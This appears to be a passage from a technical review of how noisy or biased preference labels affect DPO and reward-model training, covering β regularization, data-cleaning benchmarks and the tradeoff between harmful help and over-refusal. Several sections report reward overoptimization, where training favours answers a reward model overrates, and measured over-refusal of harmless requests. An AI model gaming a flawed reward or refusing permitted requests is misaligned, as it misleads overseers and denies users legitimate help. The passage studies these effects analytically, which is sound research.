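With enough data, stochastic noise, which divides every score difference by γ, has exactly the same effect as multiplying β by γ, at both large and small margins. For the summaries, a γ of 3.9 made 40% of labels wrong. Training on those labels with β lowered from 0.5 to about 0.13 should give the same model as training on ordinary Bradley–Terry labels (γ = 1) with β at 0.5. By interpolation, even a γ of 1 made about 21% of the summary labels and 29% of the dialogue labels "wrong", so much of what this experiment counts as noise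 is disagreement that the Bradley–Terry model already allows for.

All three kinds of noise did about equal harm at equal rates, and Gao, Alon and Metzler concluded that the rate matters more than the type. But under all three, the better answer still wins more than half the time, so none of them reverses a majority preference. Gaussian noise is meant to imitate a faulty reward model, yet the researchers drew a separate error for each answer. A real faulty reward model would repeatedly overrate the same kind of answer.

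They also tried to limit the damage with stronger regularization. Raising β generally did not help, and under random and stochastic noise it sometimes made the summaries worse. More dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did significant harm. Both results are unsurprising if noisy labels already act like a higher β, because stronger regularization then adds to the problem. The more useful test would lower β to the values given by the small-margin formula, about 0.3 for 20% flips and 0.1 for 40% flips. Still, the failure of a higher β suggests that fitting wrong labels too closely was not the main source of damage here.

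Filtering worked better. The researchers removed pairs with similar scores by keeping only those where the gold model gave the better answer a probability above some threshold. A threshold of 80% removed over half the pairs but improved the win rate at every level of stochastic and Gaussian noise, where errors are concentrated in pairs with similar scores. At 99%, too few pairs remained and performance fell. The filter did not help against random noise because it ignored the recorded labels and so left the share of wrong ones unchanged.

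The random-noise runs also serve as a control. If the filter had worked only by keeping pairs with larger true margins, it should have helped in those runs too, so the gain probably came from the lower error rate. But a lower error rate also enlarges the fitted margins, so a lower β might have produced some of the same gain without removing any pairs.

T5 was already an old, small model in 2024, and randomly flipping labels did less damage to the larger language model that Nishimori and colleagues tested in 2025.

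### Reward against divergence with flipped labels

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, came closer to comparing whole curves, as the question requires. They trained GPT-2 large to write positive film reviews, used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and plotted reward against divergence for several values of β.

Their study also tests "pointwise noise", which they created by training the reference model on poor text and leaving the preference pairs unchanged. When all of the training text was poor, a β of 0.01 did better than 0.1. On HH-RLHF, the best β fell as they trained the reference model on more of the rejected answers. A policy that starts from a weak reference model has to move further from it, so it makes sense to penalize departures less. Because pointwise noise is not label noise, these results are not evidence that a lower β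 compensates for wrong labels.

To simulate wrong labels, which they call "pairwise noise", Wu and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a randomly selected share of pairs. At a β of 0.1, models trained with 10% or 30% of pairs flipped moved away from the reference model more slowly than the model trained on clean pairs, and their reward also rose more slowly. Stronger regularization would have a similar effect. But when they flipped 40% of the pairs and lowered β, which weakens regularization, the model still performed worse than one trained on clean pairs.

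This is some of the most direct evidence that random noise can lower the frontier, with two qualifications. First, by the small-margin formula, offsetting 40% flips requires lowering β from 0.1 to 0.02, so the result counts against compensation by a lower β only if the sweep went about that low. Second, even at the right β, a close comparison keeps only 4% of its information at this flip rate, and each run made a single pass over the data. More pairs might have closed most of the gap, though no single β can undo the extra shrinkage of the largest margins.

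Wu and colleagues proposed a different loss, Dr. DPO, that gives more weight to pairs whose labels the model already finds probable. If p is the model's probability for a recorded preference, the loss is

−β′ log(average of p^(1/β′))

where β′ is a new setting with a default of 1. At the default, minimizing the loss over the whole dataset is the same as maximizing the average of p. The probabilities for a label and its reverse add up to 1, so this is one of the symmetric losses that Nishimori and colleagues recommend for random flips, with the same drawback that its margins don't measure the strength of a preference.

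They tested the method on HH-RLHF with Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's chosen answer:

| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
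| Conservative DPO | 63.5% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| Robust DPO | 64.4% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, Dr. DPO had a win rate almost 13 points higher than ordinary DPO and stayed slightly closer to the reference model, with a divergence of 7.96 against 8.32. Ordinary DPO therefore fell well short of the best trade-off between win rate and divergence that the same noisy labels allowed. Changing the loss recovered much of the difference without correcting any labels.

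But some of the win rates are odd. Dr. DPO and robust DPO both did better with 40% of the labels flipped than with no added flips. Better recovery of the true labels cannot explain this. In a second evaluation, at a temperature of 0.7, the flips did no apparent harm to ordinary DPO, which won 48.3% of comparisons without them and 48.5% with 40% flipped. Dr. DPO's lead on the flipped data shrank to eight points.

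The study also shows how much a fixed β can distort a comparison between methods. Wu and colleagues tried versions of DPO that replace the KL divergence with other measures. On the original labels, retuning β raised one version's win rate from 41.2% to 58.5%, a larger gain than the gap between DPO and Dr. DPO on flipped data. Ordinary DPO gained only a point when β went from 0.1 to 0.15. Dr. DPO kept its lead in accuracy at every β they tried.

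### Reward models keep the order but lose confidence

A trained model's win rate depends both on whether the reward ranks answers correctly and on how large its margins are. Tests of reward models can separate the two.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels at random in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of the accuracy they reached with the original labels. These percentages understate the loss because guessing is right half the time. A model that falls from 70% accuracy to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing. On RewardBench, accuracy on chat and safety comparisons did not change much until 40% of the labels were flipped.

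Confidence changed sooner. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the models' probabilities for the better answers moved toward 50% for every dataset and model size. Flipping 30% of the labels made a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model trained on UltraFeedback less overconfident, cutting the average gap between its predicted probability and actual accuracy from 18 percentage points to 9. Dividing all its rewards by a constant could also have reduced its confidence, without introducing any errors.

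This is good evidence that moderate random noise mainly shrinks margins. The assistant's behavior can still change when accuracy on safety comparisons is stable, because smaller margins make refusals less common unless the developer lowers β.

Confidence fell fastest on HH-RLHF and on a dataset of votes from a public model-comparison site. Shen and colleagues suggest that the HH-RLHF labels may have been noisier to begin with. But they also found that the two answers in an HH-RLHF pair are often very similar. This could also explain the drop, because true margins between similar answers may be small even when every label is right.

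The largest loss of accuracy was also on HH-RLHF, where the basic 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model kept only 79%. The chat version kept 93%, but its developers had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF, so it had learned from some of the unflipped labels.

Some datasets record how strongly an annotator prefers an answer. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on labels from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). Their method learns how large a margin corresponds to each grade. They corrupted the labels either by shifting them one grade up or down, with equal probability, or by replacing them with a random grade. They then tested the reward models on RewardBench and a similar benchmark, RM-Bench:

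| Labels changed | RewardBench, all categories | RewardBench, safety | RM-Bench, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 89.7% | 87.3% |
| 50% shifted | 82.9% | 89.5% | 91.9% |
| 100% shifted | 84.6% | 85.3% | 87.8% |
| 25% random | 80.4% | 88.5% | 83.9% |
| 50% random | 75.7% | 87.8% | 82.6% |
| 75% random | 72.2% | 74.3% | 81.5% |
| 100% random | 53.2% | 48.0% | 39.8% |

The shifts that Afsharrad and colleagues call "systematic" are milder than the word suggests. A shift of one grade can turn a slight preference into a tie but can never reverse a preference, and because upward and downward shifts are equally likely, they mostly cancel out. The experiment does not include errors that all go in one direction, such as those of an annotator who habitually favors refusals and so shifts every label toward the refusal.

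Random grades also reverse fewer preferences than their percentages suggest. Three of the seven grades favor the wrong answer, so replacing half the labels reverses about 21% of preferences. At that level, safety accuracy fell by only two points on RewardBench and five on RM-Bench, in line with what Shen and colleagues found two years earlier. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences have a clearer signal than others. But scores for single categories vary a good deal by chance. On RewardBench's reasoning comparisons, for example, accuracy was 62% with half the labels random and 72% with three-quarters random.

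The same paper illustrates how reward scale can make a comparison misleading. The average margin on wrongly ranked pairs was 3.8 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model and 0.5 for the new method. Afsharrad and colleagues describe this as an 87% reduction in error severity. But each model has its own scale, and the new method includes a penalty that keeps its scale small. Dividing all the Bradley–Terry model's scores by eight would produce a similar reduction without changing any rankings.

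### When noisy labels need more regularization

A reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still be a poor training signal, because optimization favors answers that the reward model overrates. This can make the best β higher for noisy labels, even though shrinking margins alone would call for a lower β.

The 2023 ensemble experiments by Coste and colleagues provide some evidence of this. With a single reward model, the KL weight that gave the best final gold reward was 0.01, both with clean labels and with 25% of them wrong. When the language model instead trained on the average score of five reward models, noise raised the best weight from 0.01 to 0.1. Under the small-margin formula, flipping 25% of the labels should have halved the best weight to 0.005. The researchers could easily have missed a drop that small, but the increase to 0.1 is the opposite of what the formula predicts.

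The five reward models also disagreed much more after training on noisy labels. Their disagreement then grew by a factor of about 2.5 as the language model optimized their average score, but by only about 20% when the researchers penalized answers on which the reward models disagreed. Each reward model made five passes over the data, enough to learn some wrong labels differently from the others, so the disagreement probably marks answers that some of them overrated.

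Ensembles also improved performance and limited overoptimization with 35% of labels wrong. In the best-of-many sampling tests, the penalized ensemble's gain in average gold reward was far larger with noisy labels than with clean ones. However, its win rate against answers chosen by single reward models was nearly the same, at 57% with clean labels and 58% with noisy ones.

### Labels from small models and hurried people

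*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) used the mistakes of weaker judges instead of artificially flipped labels. A small language model wrote example answers, and a larger one learned to imitate them through supervised finetuning. The small model then compared pairs of the larger model's answers, and the larger model trained on those comparisons with DPO. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries, and a mixture of everyday instructions and unsafe requests that the model should refuse. In one setting, a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 70-billion-parameter one.

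Supervised finetuning worked fairly well, and the larger models did better than the small ones they had imitated. DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the larger models worse. The small model's comparisons were clearly part of the problem, because DPO improved the same starting model on the mathematics task when the researchers replaced the small model with an oracle that always chose the better answer.

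They also varied β with both sources of labels. With the oracle, DPO worked best under weak regularization (low β). With the small model's comparisons, weak regularization led to overoptimization, and DPO helped only within a narrow range of β. A penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimization also kept the model from unlearning the errors it had picked up from the example answers. If unreliable labels had only shrunk the margins, lowering β would have compensated for them instead of causing overoptimization.

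An example shows how an error rate well below 20% can do this. Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a math problem are right, 55% are plainly wrong, and 5% are wrong but convincing. One judge knows the right answer but flips 20% of labels at random. Another makes no random mistakes but always prefers a convincing wrong answer to a right one, so it mislabels only about 8% of comparisons between a right and a wrong answer.

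From the random judge's labels, a reward model learns to score right answers above all wrong ones by log 4. Assume that from the other judge's labels it learns to score right answers 2 points above plainly wrong ones, and convincing wrong answers another 2 points higher. The formula for the best model then gives these shares of right answers after training:

| β | Random errors, 20% | Consistent errors, 8% |
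|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 57% | 54% |
| 1 | 73% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 13% |

Lowering β keeps helping when the errors are random, but when they are consistent, accuracy peaks at 54% and then collapses. This happens because the convincing wrong answers, rare at first, become more common as β falls, and they make up 87% of the model's answers at a β of 0.5.

Repeated training can make this worse. Ye and colleagues ran several rounds of DPO, each on new answers from the latest model. As convincing wrong answers become more common, they appear in more comparisons, so a judge that made few mistakes at first makes more. Random flips do not increase this way, because their rate does not depend on what the model writes.

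Another 2025 experiment also indicates that label flips that depend on content may do more harm than random ones. Xu and colleagues flipped 20% of UltraFeedback labels according to the content of each pair, and ordinary DPO kept 86% of its accuracy. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of labels at random in the same dataset, and their reward models kept 93% to 95% of their accuracy. The models and training methods differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

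Ye and colleagues got better results by using the same unreliable comparisons to correct the finetuning data. In their method, iterative label refinement, the judge compares an example answer from the data with a new one from the model. The new answer replaces the old one if the judge prefers it, and the researchers repeat the finetuning on the updated data. A wrong comparison then spoils one example instead of becoming part of a reward that training maximizes. The method outperformed DPO on mathematics, database queries and the mixture of everyday and unsafe requests. It also did better when people working under time pressure wrote the examples and made the comparisons for a 70-billion-parameter model.

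For the mixed task, GPT-4o scored the answers with a single win rate, so it is unclear whether the bad comparisons hurt safety or helpfulness more. The study also did not compare its weak judges with random noise at the same error rate. Randomly flipping the same share of the oracle's labels and repeating the sweep of β would show how much of the damage came from the errors being consistent rather than from how many there were.

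## Experiments that clean real preference data

To test a cleaning method on real data, researchers usually train one model on the original pairs and another on the cleaned pairs, then compare the models' answers. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) makes an unusually broad comparison of this kind with a benchmark called PrefCleanBench.

### Thirteen methods on four datasets

The benchmark covers 13 cleaning methods and four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, which has about 9,000 pairs rated by people. For each version of each dataset, Yeh and Li first trained Llama 3 8B to imitate the chosen answers, then trained it with DPO for one pass over the pairs, with β = 0.1. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the resulting model's answers.

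Eight of the methods use other models to find suspect labels. They use GPT-4o to score both answers, reward models trained on the same dataset to find the pairs with the lowest margins, or a committee of six public reward models to vote on each label. The committee flags a label either by majority or only when the vote is unanimous. In each case, Yeh and Li tried both removing the flagged pairs and reversing their labels. The remaining five methods use simple measures of the text. Two of these keep about 6,000 prompts, chosen for complexity or variety, without using the labels.

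These are the average rewards for ten of the methods and for the original data:

| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Majority vote, reverse | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| Unanimous vote, reverse | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
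| GPT-4o, remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| GPT-4o, reverse | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Low margin, remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Low margin, reverse | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| Keep complex prompts | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |
| Keep varied prompts | 6.770 | 3.905 | 7.174 | 6.682 |

Cleaning lowered the reward in 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset. Only one of the 13 methods, removing the pairs that a majority of the committee disputed, raised the reward on all four datasets. Reversing labels raised it in only 3 of 20 cases, and one of those gains was 0.005.

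Yeh and Li argue that reversal fails partly because many flagged pairs have no good answer to choose. They read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs the committee had flagged and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe a list of products without any information about them. They also found that some of the flagged labels were correct.

This explains why removal might do better than reversal, but it doesn't explain the rest of the PKU-SafeRLHF results. Removing the pairs that the whole committee disputed cut the reward from 6.318 to 3.273, while removing all the pairs that a majority disputed, which include the first set, raised it to 8.478. If the committee were only finding bad pairs, removing some of them should have given part of the benefit of removing them all. Three of the four voting methods also scored within 0.1 of one another, near 3.2. One possible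 explanation is that small changes in the data switch the model between two behaviors, such as refusing most harmful prompts and answering most of them. An average reward can't test this, but separate rates for harmful answers and refusals could.

The benchmark's other measure is a "win-tie rate", the share of 200 comparisons in which GPT-4o judged the cleaned-data model's answer at least as good as the original model's. A rate above 50% doesn't necessarily mean the cleaned-data model is better, because ties count toward it. If 30% of comparisons were tied, two equally good models would each have a rate of 65%. The rate was above 50% in 24 of the 30 cases where the average reward fell.

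### Other training methods and models

Yeh and Li repeated the majority-vote removal with seven other training methods, including IPO, SLiC and robust DPO. Counting ordinary DPO, cleaning raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of training method and dataset. It fell in the other two. With CPO, which trains without a reference model, the reward on HelpSteer2 fell from 6.920 to 4.305, although GPT-4o still gave the cleaned-data model a win-tie rate of 70.5%, so the two measures conflict. With KTO, which learns from individual good and bad answers instead of pairs, the reward on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 3.826 to 3.369.

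The gains were less general across base models. With four other models, from 1 to 7 billion parameters, cleaning always helped on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. The gains on PKU-SafeRLHF ranged from 1.4 to 2.7 points across all five models. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, cleaning lowered the reward in five of eight cases, and all eight changes were small. The two datasets that benefited have many safety comparisons, where both answers are often harmful. Given this pattern, the gains are unlikely to be due to pure chance.

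The choice of training method mattered at least as much as the cleaning. On the original PKU-SafeRLHF labels, the average reward ranged from 3.568 with CPO to 6.318 with DPO, a wider gap than the 2.2 points DPO gained from the committee's removals. Robust DPO, whose loss corrects for random flips, did worse than ordinary DPO on all four original datasets. But Yeh and Li list a single β of 0.1 for preference training. The same β can regularize more strongly under one loss than under another, so some of these differences between methods may come from a poorly chosen β.

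### What changed besides the labels

The same objection applies to the comparison between original and cleaned data. Removing disputed pairs can have the same effect as lowering β, and the benchmark included no runs on the original data with a lower β. Yeh and Li estimate that the committee took less than six hours to score HH-RLHF on four H200 processors, and that one preference-training run took less than an hour and a half. A developer could therefore try about four other values of β in the time the committee takes.

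Yeh and Li did tune the cleaning methods that remove or reverse a fixed share of the data, trying 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and reporting the best. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the lowest-margin pairs gave rewards of 5.998, 6.482, 5.884 and 5.870 at those four shares. Only the 20% result, which is the one in the main results, is higher than the 6.318 reached without cleaning. The baseline might have improved by as much if they had tried four values of β and reported the best. The scores also rise and fall irregularly by about half a point as the share changes, so a difference of that size between two methods may be noise. The majority vote has no share to tune, and its gains on PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF are larger.

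Cleaning also changed the reference model. Before DPO, each model learned to imitate the chosen answers in its own version of the dataset. Most of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF counted as unsafe in the audit by Kumar and colleagues, so a model that imitates all of them learns to give many unsafe answers. If the committee removed a disproportionate share of these, the model trained on the cleaned data would have been safer even before DPO. Such a gain could move the frontier, but it would come from better examples to imitate, not from more accurate preferences. Starting every DPO run from the same fine-tuned model would separate the two effects.

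The amount of training also differed. The 6,000 complex prompts are about a twelfth of PKU-SafeRLHF, and every run made one pass over its data, so the model trained on them received about a twelfth as many updates. It still scored 7.034, compared with 6.318 for the full dataset, and the model trained on the varied prompts scored 7.174. Neither selection used the labels, yet they achieved 33% and 40% of the committee's gain on this dataset, and more than half of it on HH-RLHF. Less training keeps a model closer to its reference model, much as a higher β does, so the model trained on the full dataset may have trained for too long. The selections also changed the mix of prompts, which could itself have helped. The main comparison also has no control that randomly removes as many pairs as the committee did.

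Even with these controls, the benchmark could not show a frontier between safety and helpfulness, because each of its measures combines the two. GPT-4o is instructed to give a single score from 1 to 10 covering harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail. Most of the prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF are deliberately harmful, so a model that learned to refuse almost everything might score well, and its behavior on harmless requests would hardly affect the result.

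Reward models were used both to choose which pairs to remove and to score the trained models, so the scores could favor cleaning. To address this, Yeh and Li used a main scoring model that was not on the committee and checked the results with two other reward models. Majority-vote removal beat no cleaning in seven of the eight combinations of these two scorers and the four datasets. The exception was UltraFeedback scored by QRM, where all 13 cleaned versions scored below the original. Yeh and Li also had people compare answers to 50 HH-RLHF prompts from the models trained on original and majority-cleaned data, and they report high agreement between the human judgments and GPT-4o's.

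These checks make it unlikely that the gain reflects a quirk of a single reward model. They are weaker evidence that it doesn't come from a bias reward models share, such as higher scores for a particular style of refusal. The developer of QRM also built one of the six models on the committee. The scorers sometimes disagreed too. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a method that drops pairs according to how much the prompt helps to predict the chosen answer got the highest score from QRM, but scored slightly below no cleaning on the main scorer. The human check covered only HH-RLHF, not the dataset with the largest gain.

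### Removing suspect pairs against removing random ones

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared targeted removal of preference pairs with random removal of the same number, although they trained only reward models. They used about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix, and reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. To find suspect pairs, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's internal activity into a few active features at a time, many of which correspond to recognizable ideas. With GPT-4o's help, they selected 32 safety-related features. A pair got a low score if these features did not mark the chosen answer as safer than the rejected one, and they removed the lowest-scoring pairs.

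Removing 4% of the pairs in this way gave safety accuracy on RewardBench of 94.2% for the smaller model and 96.5% for the larger, compared with 93.0% and 94.3% for random removal. Targeted removal did better than random removal at all five removal rates, from 2% to 10%, by a little over one percentage point on average. On ordinary chat comparisons, it was never more than two points behind.

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so larger margins can't explain the gain, and the random control rules out the smaller dataset as the cause. But the method removes pairs whose chosen answer doesn't look safer, so the remaining data favor safe-looking answers more consistently. That could partly amount to giving safety more weight. A more conventional cleaning method, removing the pairs with the lowest reward margins, beat random removal by only about a quarter of a point on average.

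Shi and colleagues also did the reverse, deliberately flipping labels. With 0.5% of labels flipped at random, the smaller model's safety accuracy was 93.2%. When they flipped the 0.5% of pairs with the highest safety scores, about 500 pairs, it was 83.1%. With 5% flipped, it was 92.8% after random flips and 71.8% after targeted ones, although the targeted flips left chat accuracy intact. Random errors at these rates would shrink margins by at most 10%, but errors concentrated on the clearest safety judgments changed which answers the model ranked higher.

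### Arena voters and refusals

Targeted errors of this kind need not be deliberate. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found a similar pattern in votes from LMArena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. They also used a sparse autoencoder, but applied it to the differences between the two answers in each pair. It represented these differences with 32 features, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model then briefly described each feature, and a regression estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of winning, controlling for length.

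Refusal had the largest effect of any feature. Refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, and the two answers differed in this way in 16% of pairs. In the pairs where the feature was strongest, Movva and colleagues found correct refusals of toxic requests, often next to an unsafe answer that the voter had preferred. Annotators of HH-RLHF had the opposite preference, and complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets would train on contradictory preferences about refusals.

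Movva and colleagues then trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the Arena votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Its safety accuracy was 8.9%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. After they reversed the labels of up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%. Accuracy on other abilities, including mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error. The reversed labels were a very small share of the votes, which came from two releases with roughly 240,000 comparisons before filtering.

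Regularization strength can't explain an accuracy of 8.9%, which is far below chance. If noise only shrank the differences between scores, the best answer would still score highest and accuracy would stay the same. If noise erased the differences entirely, the model would be guessing, and its accuracy would be about 25%. To fall so far below that, the model must have learned to prefer the wrong answers.

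Adjusting β can't correct the error either when a developer trains a language model on such a reward. Suppose a model refuses a toxic request half the time, and the reward model scores refusing 1 point lower than complying. Training reduces the refusal rate to 27% with β = 1, to 12% with β = 0.5, and to 38% with β = 2. No value of β raises the rate above the original 50%. If relabelling leads the reward model to score refusing 1 point higher instead, training with β = 1 raises the rate to 73%.

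The developer could also add safety pairs from another dataset and give them enough weight to outweigh the Arena users' votes. That might work, but a general bonus for refusing would also apply to harmless requests, where voters reasonably dislike refusals. Movva and colleagues changed only the pairs where refusing was right. They used the dataset to find those pairs, but they decided themselves that refusals should win.

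This is strong evidence that relabelling can change what a reward model learns in a way that adjusting β cannot. It is weaker evidence about assistants, because Movva and colleagues did not train a language model against either reward model. A single safety accuracy also doesn't show how the relabelled reward model would treat refusals of harmless requests. Even after relabelling, the reward model's safety accuracy was 46.2%, so it chose the wrong answer on more than half the tests.

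The Arena votes may be sincere preferences that are wrong only if read as judgments of safety. Voters also chose unsafe answers for reasons other than disliking refusals. Answers that avoided sexual descriptions had a win rate 14 points lower, and this effect didn't change when Movva and colleagues excluded every pair with an explicit refusal. Reversing such votes replaces the users' preferences with the developer's rules, which a developer may have good reasons to do, but which is different from correcting mistakes.

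The same choice affects evaluation, since many developers use Arena rankings to compare models. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the rankings with 1,000 labels reversed, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the site's scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A model trained on the relabelled data could therefore rank lower under the original labels because it refuses toxic requests.

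Experts, too, often prefer answers that they don't rate as safer. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians chose between pairs of medical answers and also rated the answers on safety criteria. In about 5,200 comparisons, they rated the preferred answer no higher than the rejected one on harmlessness 46% of the time and on accuracy 39% of the time. Most of these were ties. They rated the preferred answer as less safe in only 4% of cases and less accurate in 2.1%. A safety audit would therefore reverse few of their choices, but almost half of the choices don't show which answer is less harmful, and cleaning the labels can't add that information.

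### Measuring over-refusal separately

A method for selecting safety data can appear to work because it makes the model refuse more requests of every kind. *DOG-DPO* (2026), which trains on a selected subset of safety pairs, tests for this with 250 safe prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones. Kumar and colleagues also used XSTest and found almost no over-refusal with any of their training methods, but they used filtered data for all of them.

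Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, provide the closest thing to a fair comparison. Their study is mainly about steering models through their internal activity, but it includes DPO runs on different amounts of original and filtered PKU-SafeRLHF data. The filtered set contains the 5,406 pairs, out of 63,094, that have one safe and one unsafe answer. All the runs start from the same Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, so the reference model stays fixed. The table shows how often the model gave harmful help when the prompt told it not to refuse:

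| Training pairs | Original data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| About 5,000 | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 40,000 | 12.2% | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | – |

The rate was 34.9% without preference training. About 2,000 filtered pairs reduced it as much as 40,000 original ones, and 5,406 filtered pairs reduced it far more than the whole dataset did. Dataset size can't explain this, since the difference is large at equal size. Each result in the table comes from a single training run, but repeated runs on 100 and 200 pairs varied by only about half a percentage point.

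Like the filter behind PiKacHHU, however, this one selected pairs with a clear safety contrast and did not correct any labels. The result therefore supports selecting relevant data, which is broader than removing errors. β was again fixed at 0.1. Clear contrasts push a model further from its starting point at the same β, so training on the original data might have been more effective with weaker regularization.

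Guan and colleagues used XSTest to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests a model refuses, for models trained on the filtered pairs. For the small Qwen model, it rose from 47.6% to 69.2%. That model had also almost stopped giving harmful help under that attack, so the change looks at least partly like a move along the frontier. Larger models did better. With Llama 3.1 8B, harmful help under the same attack fell from 29.7% to zero, and over-refusal also fell slightly, from 10.8% to 8.8%. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, harmful help fell from 21.7% to 4.8%, while over-refusal rose from 3.2% to 5.2%.

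The Llama result is a clear improvement on the model before preference training, but it doesn't establish that filtering moved the frontier between harmful help and over-refusal. Showing this would require over-refusal rates for models trained on the original pairs as well, at several values of β. The experiments by size, which compare original and filtered data directly, report only the rate of harmful help.

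Guan and colleagues also tested how much the small model's over-refusal depended on later training. They fine-tuned the model, and a copy that had never received preference training, on 20,000 ordinary instructions. Over-refusal fell to 32.4% in the preference-trained model and 30.4% in the copy, which narrowed the gap between them from 21.6 points to two. The gap in harmful help under the attack remained as large as before, with the preference-trained model giving such help in 17.0% of cases and the copy in 51.9%. Judging the filtered data only by the model before this fine-tuning would have made the tradeoff between safety and over-refusal look worse than it needed to be.

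A model's behaviour after training also depends on the rule that defines a good label. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) made this rule explicit. A language model recorded facts about each prompt and answer, such as the topic, whether the user wanted a method, and whether the answer was a refusal. Eight fixed rules then turned these facts into verdicts, and the answer with the better verdict was labelled as preferred. After DPO on 465 pairs labelled this way, a model refused 85.0% of 655 toxic prompts and 40.8% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, averaged over five training runs.

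Anyone can recompute these labels from the recorded facts, so they contain no errors from inattention. But the rules treat a useful answer to any how-to question on a sensitive topic, including privacy, as harmful. If the language model classifies a question about hiding one's own phone number as a privacy question, the rules label a refusal as the better response. That label would be consistent but would still train the model to over-refuse, and a cleaning method that looks for inconsistent labels would not correct it.

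## Limits on safety and helpfulness that are not label errors

Even if every label were correct, there would still be a tradeoff between safety and helpfulness. Its severity depends partly on things that cleaning labels doesn't change: the rule annotators apply, the prompts and answers the developer includes, and how far the model extends what it learned on one prompt to similar ones.

### One label for two questions

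A detailed answer to "How to become a serial killer" is more helpful than a refusal, in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked, but the refusal is safer. An annotator who can give only one label has to weigh helpfulness against safety. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected separate labels for the two goals in *Safe RLHF*. Their annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

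For comparison, annotators also gave single overall preferences on the answers from the first round of training. They agreed with one another on 61.7% of these, compared with 69.0% of the helpfulness labels and 66.5% of the safety labels. If random flips caused all the disagreement, the flip rates would be about 26%, 19% and 21%. By the small-margin formula, training on the overall preferences would then keep 48% of a margin, and training on the separate labels around 60%. A slightly lower β could offset that difference, but no β can recover which answer was safer if annotators recorded only which one they preferred overall.

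Training on the single labels made the model notably more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than training on separate labels did. This might only be because the annotators gave helpfulness more weight. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which describes the dataset of that name, reports that separate labels on the same answers improved results on both goals, but the training algorithm also differed.

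Over three rounds, Safe RLHF reduced the share of harmful answers from 53.1% to 2.5%. Based on human judges' ratings, the final model would beat the original about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. But the researchers added new adversarial prompts from the second round on, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Dai and colleagues also adjusted the weight on safety during training, raising it when the average predicted harm was above a limit and lowering it otherwise. This worked better than seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. In theory, some fixed weight should do equally well, because the best model under a limit on average harm also maximizes a weighted sum of the two rewards. The advantage must come from a weight they didn't try or from the course of training.

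### Rules for refusals and for answers

OpenAI has tried replacing annotators' overall judgments with explicit rules. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke the company's instructions into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". A language model estimated whether each statement was true of an answer, and a weighted sum of these estimates was added to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Human evaluators familiar with the policy then compared three versions of a large model:

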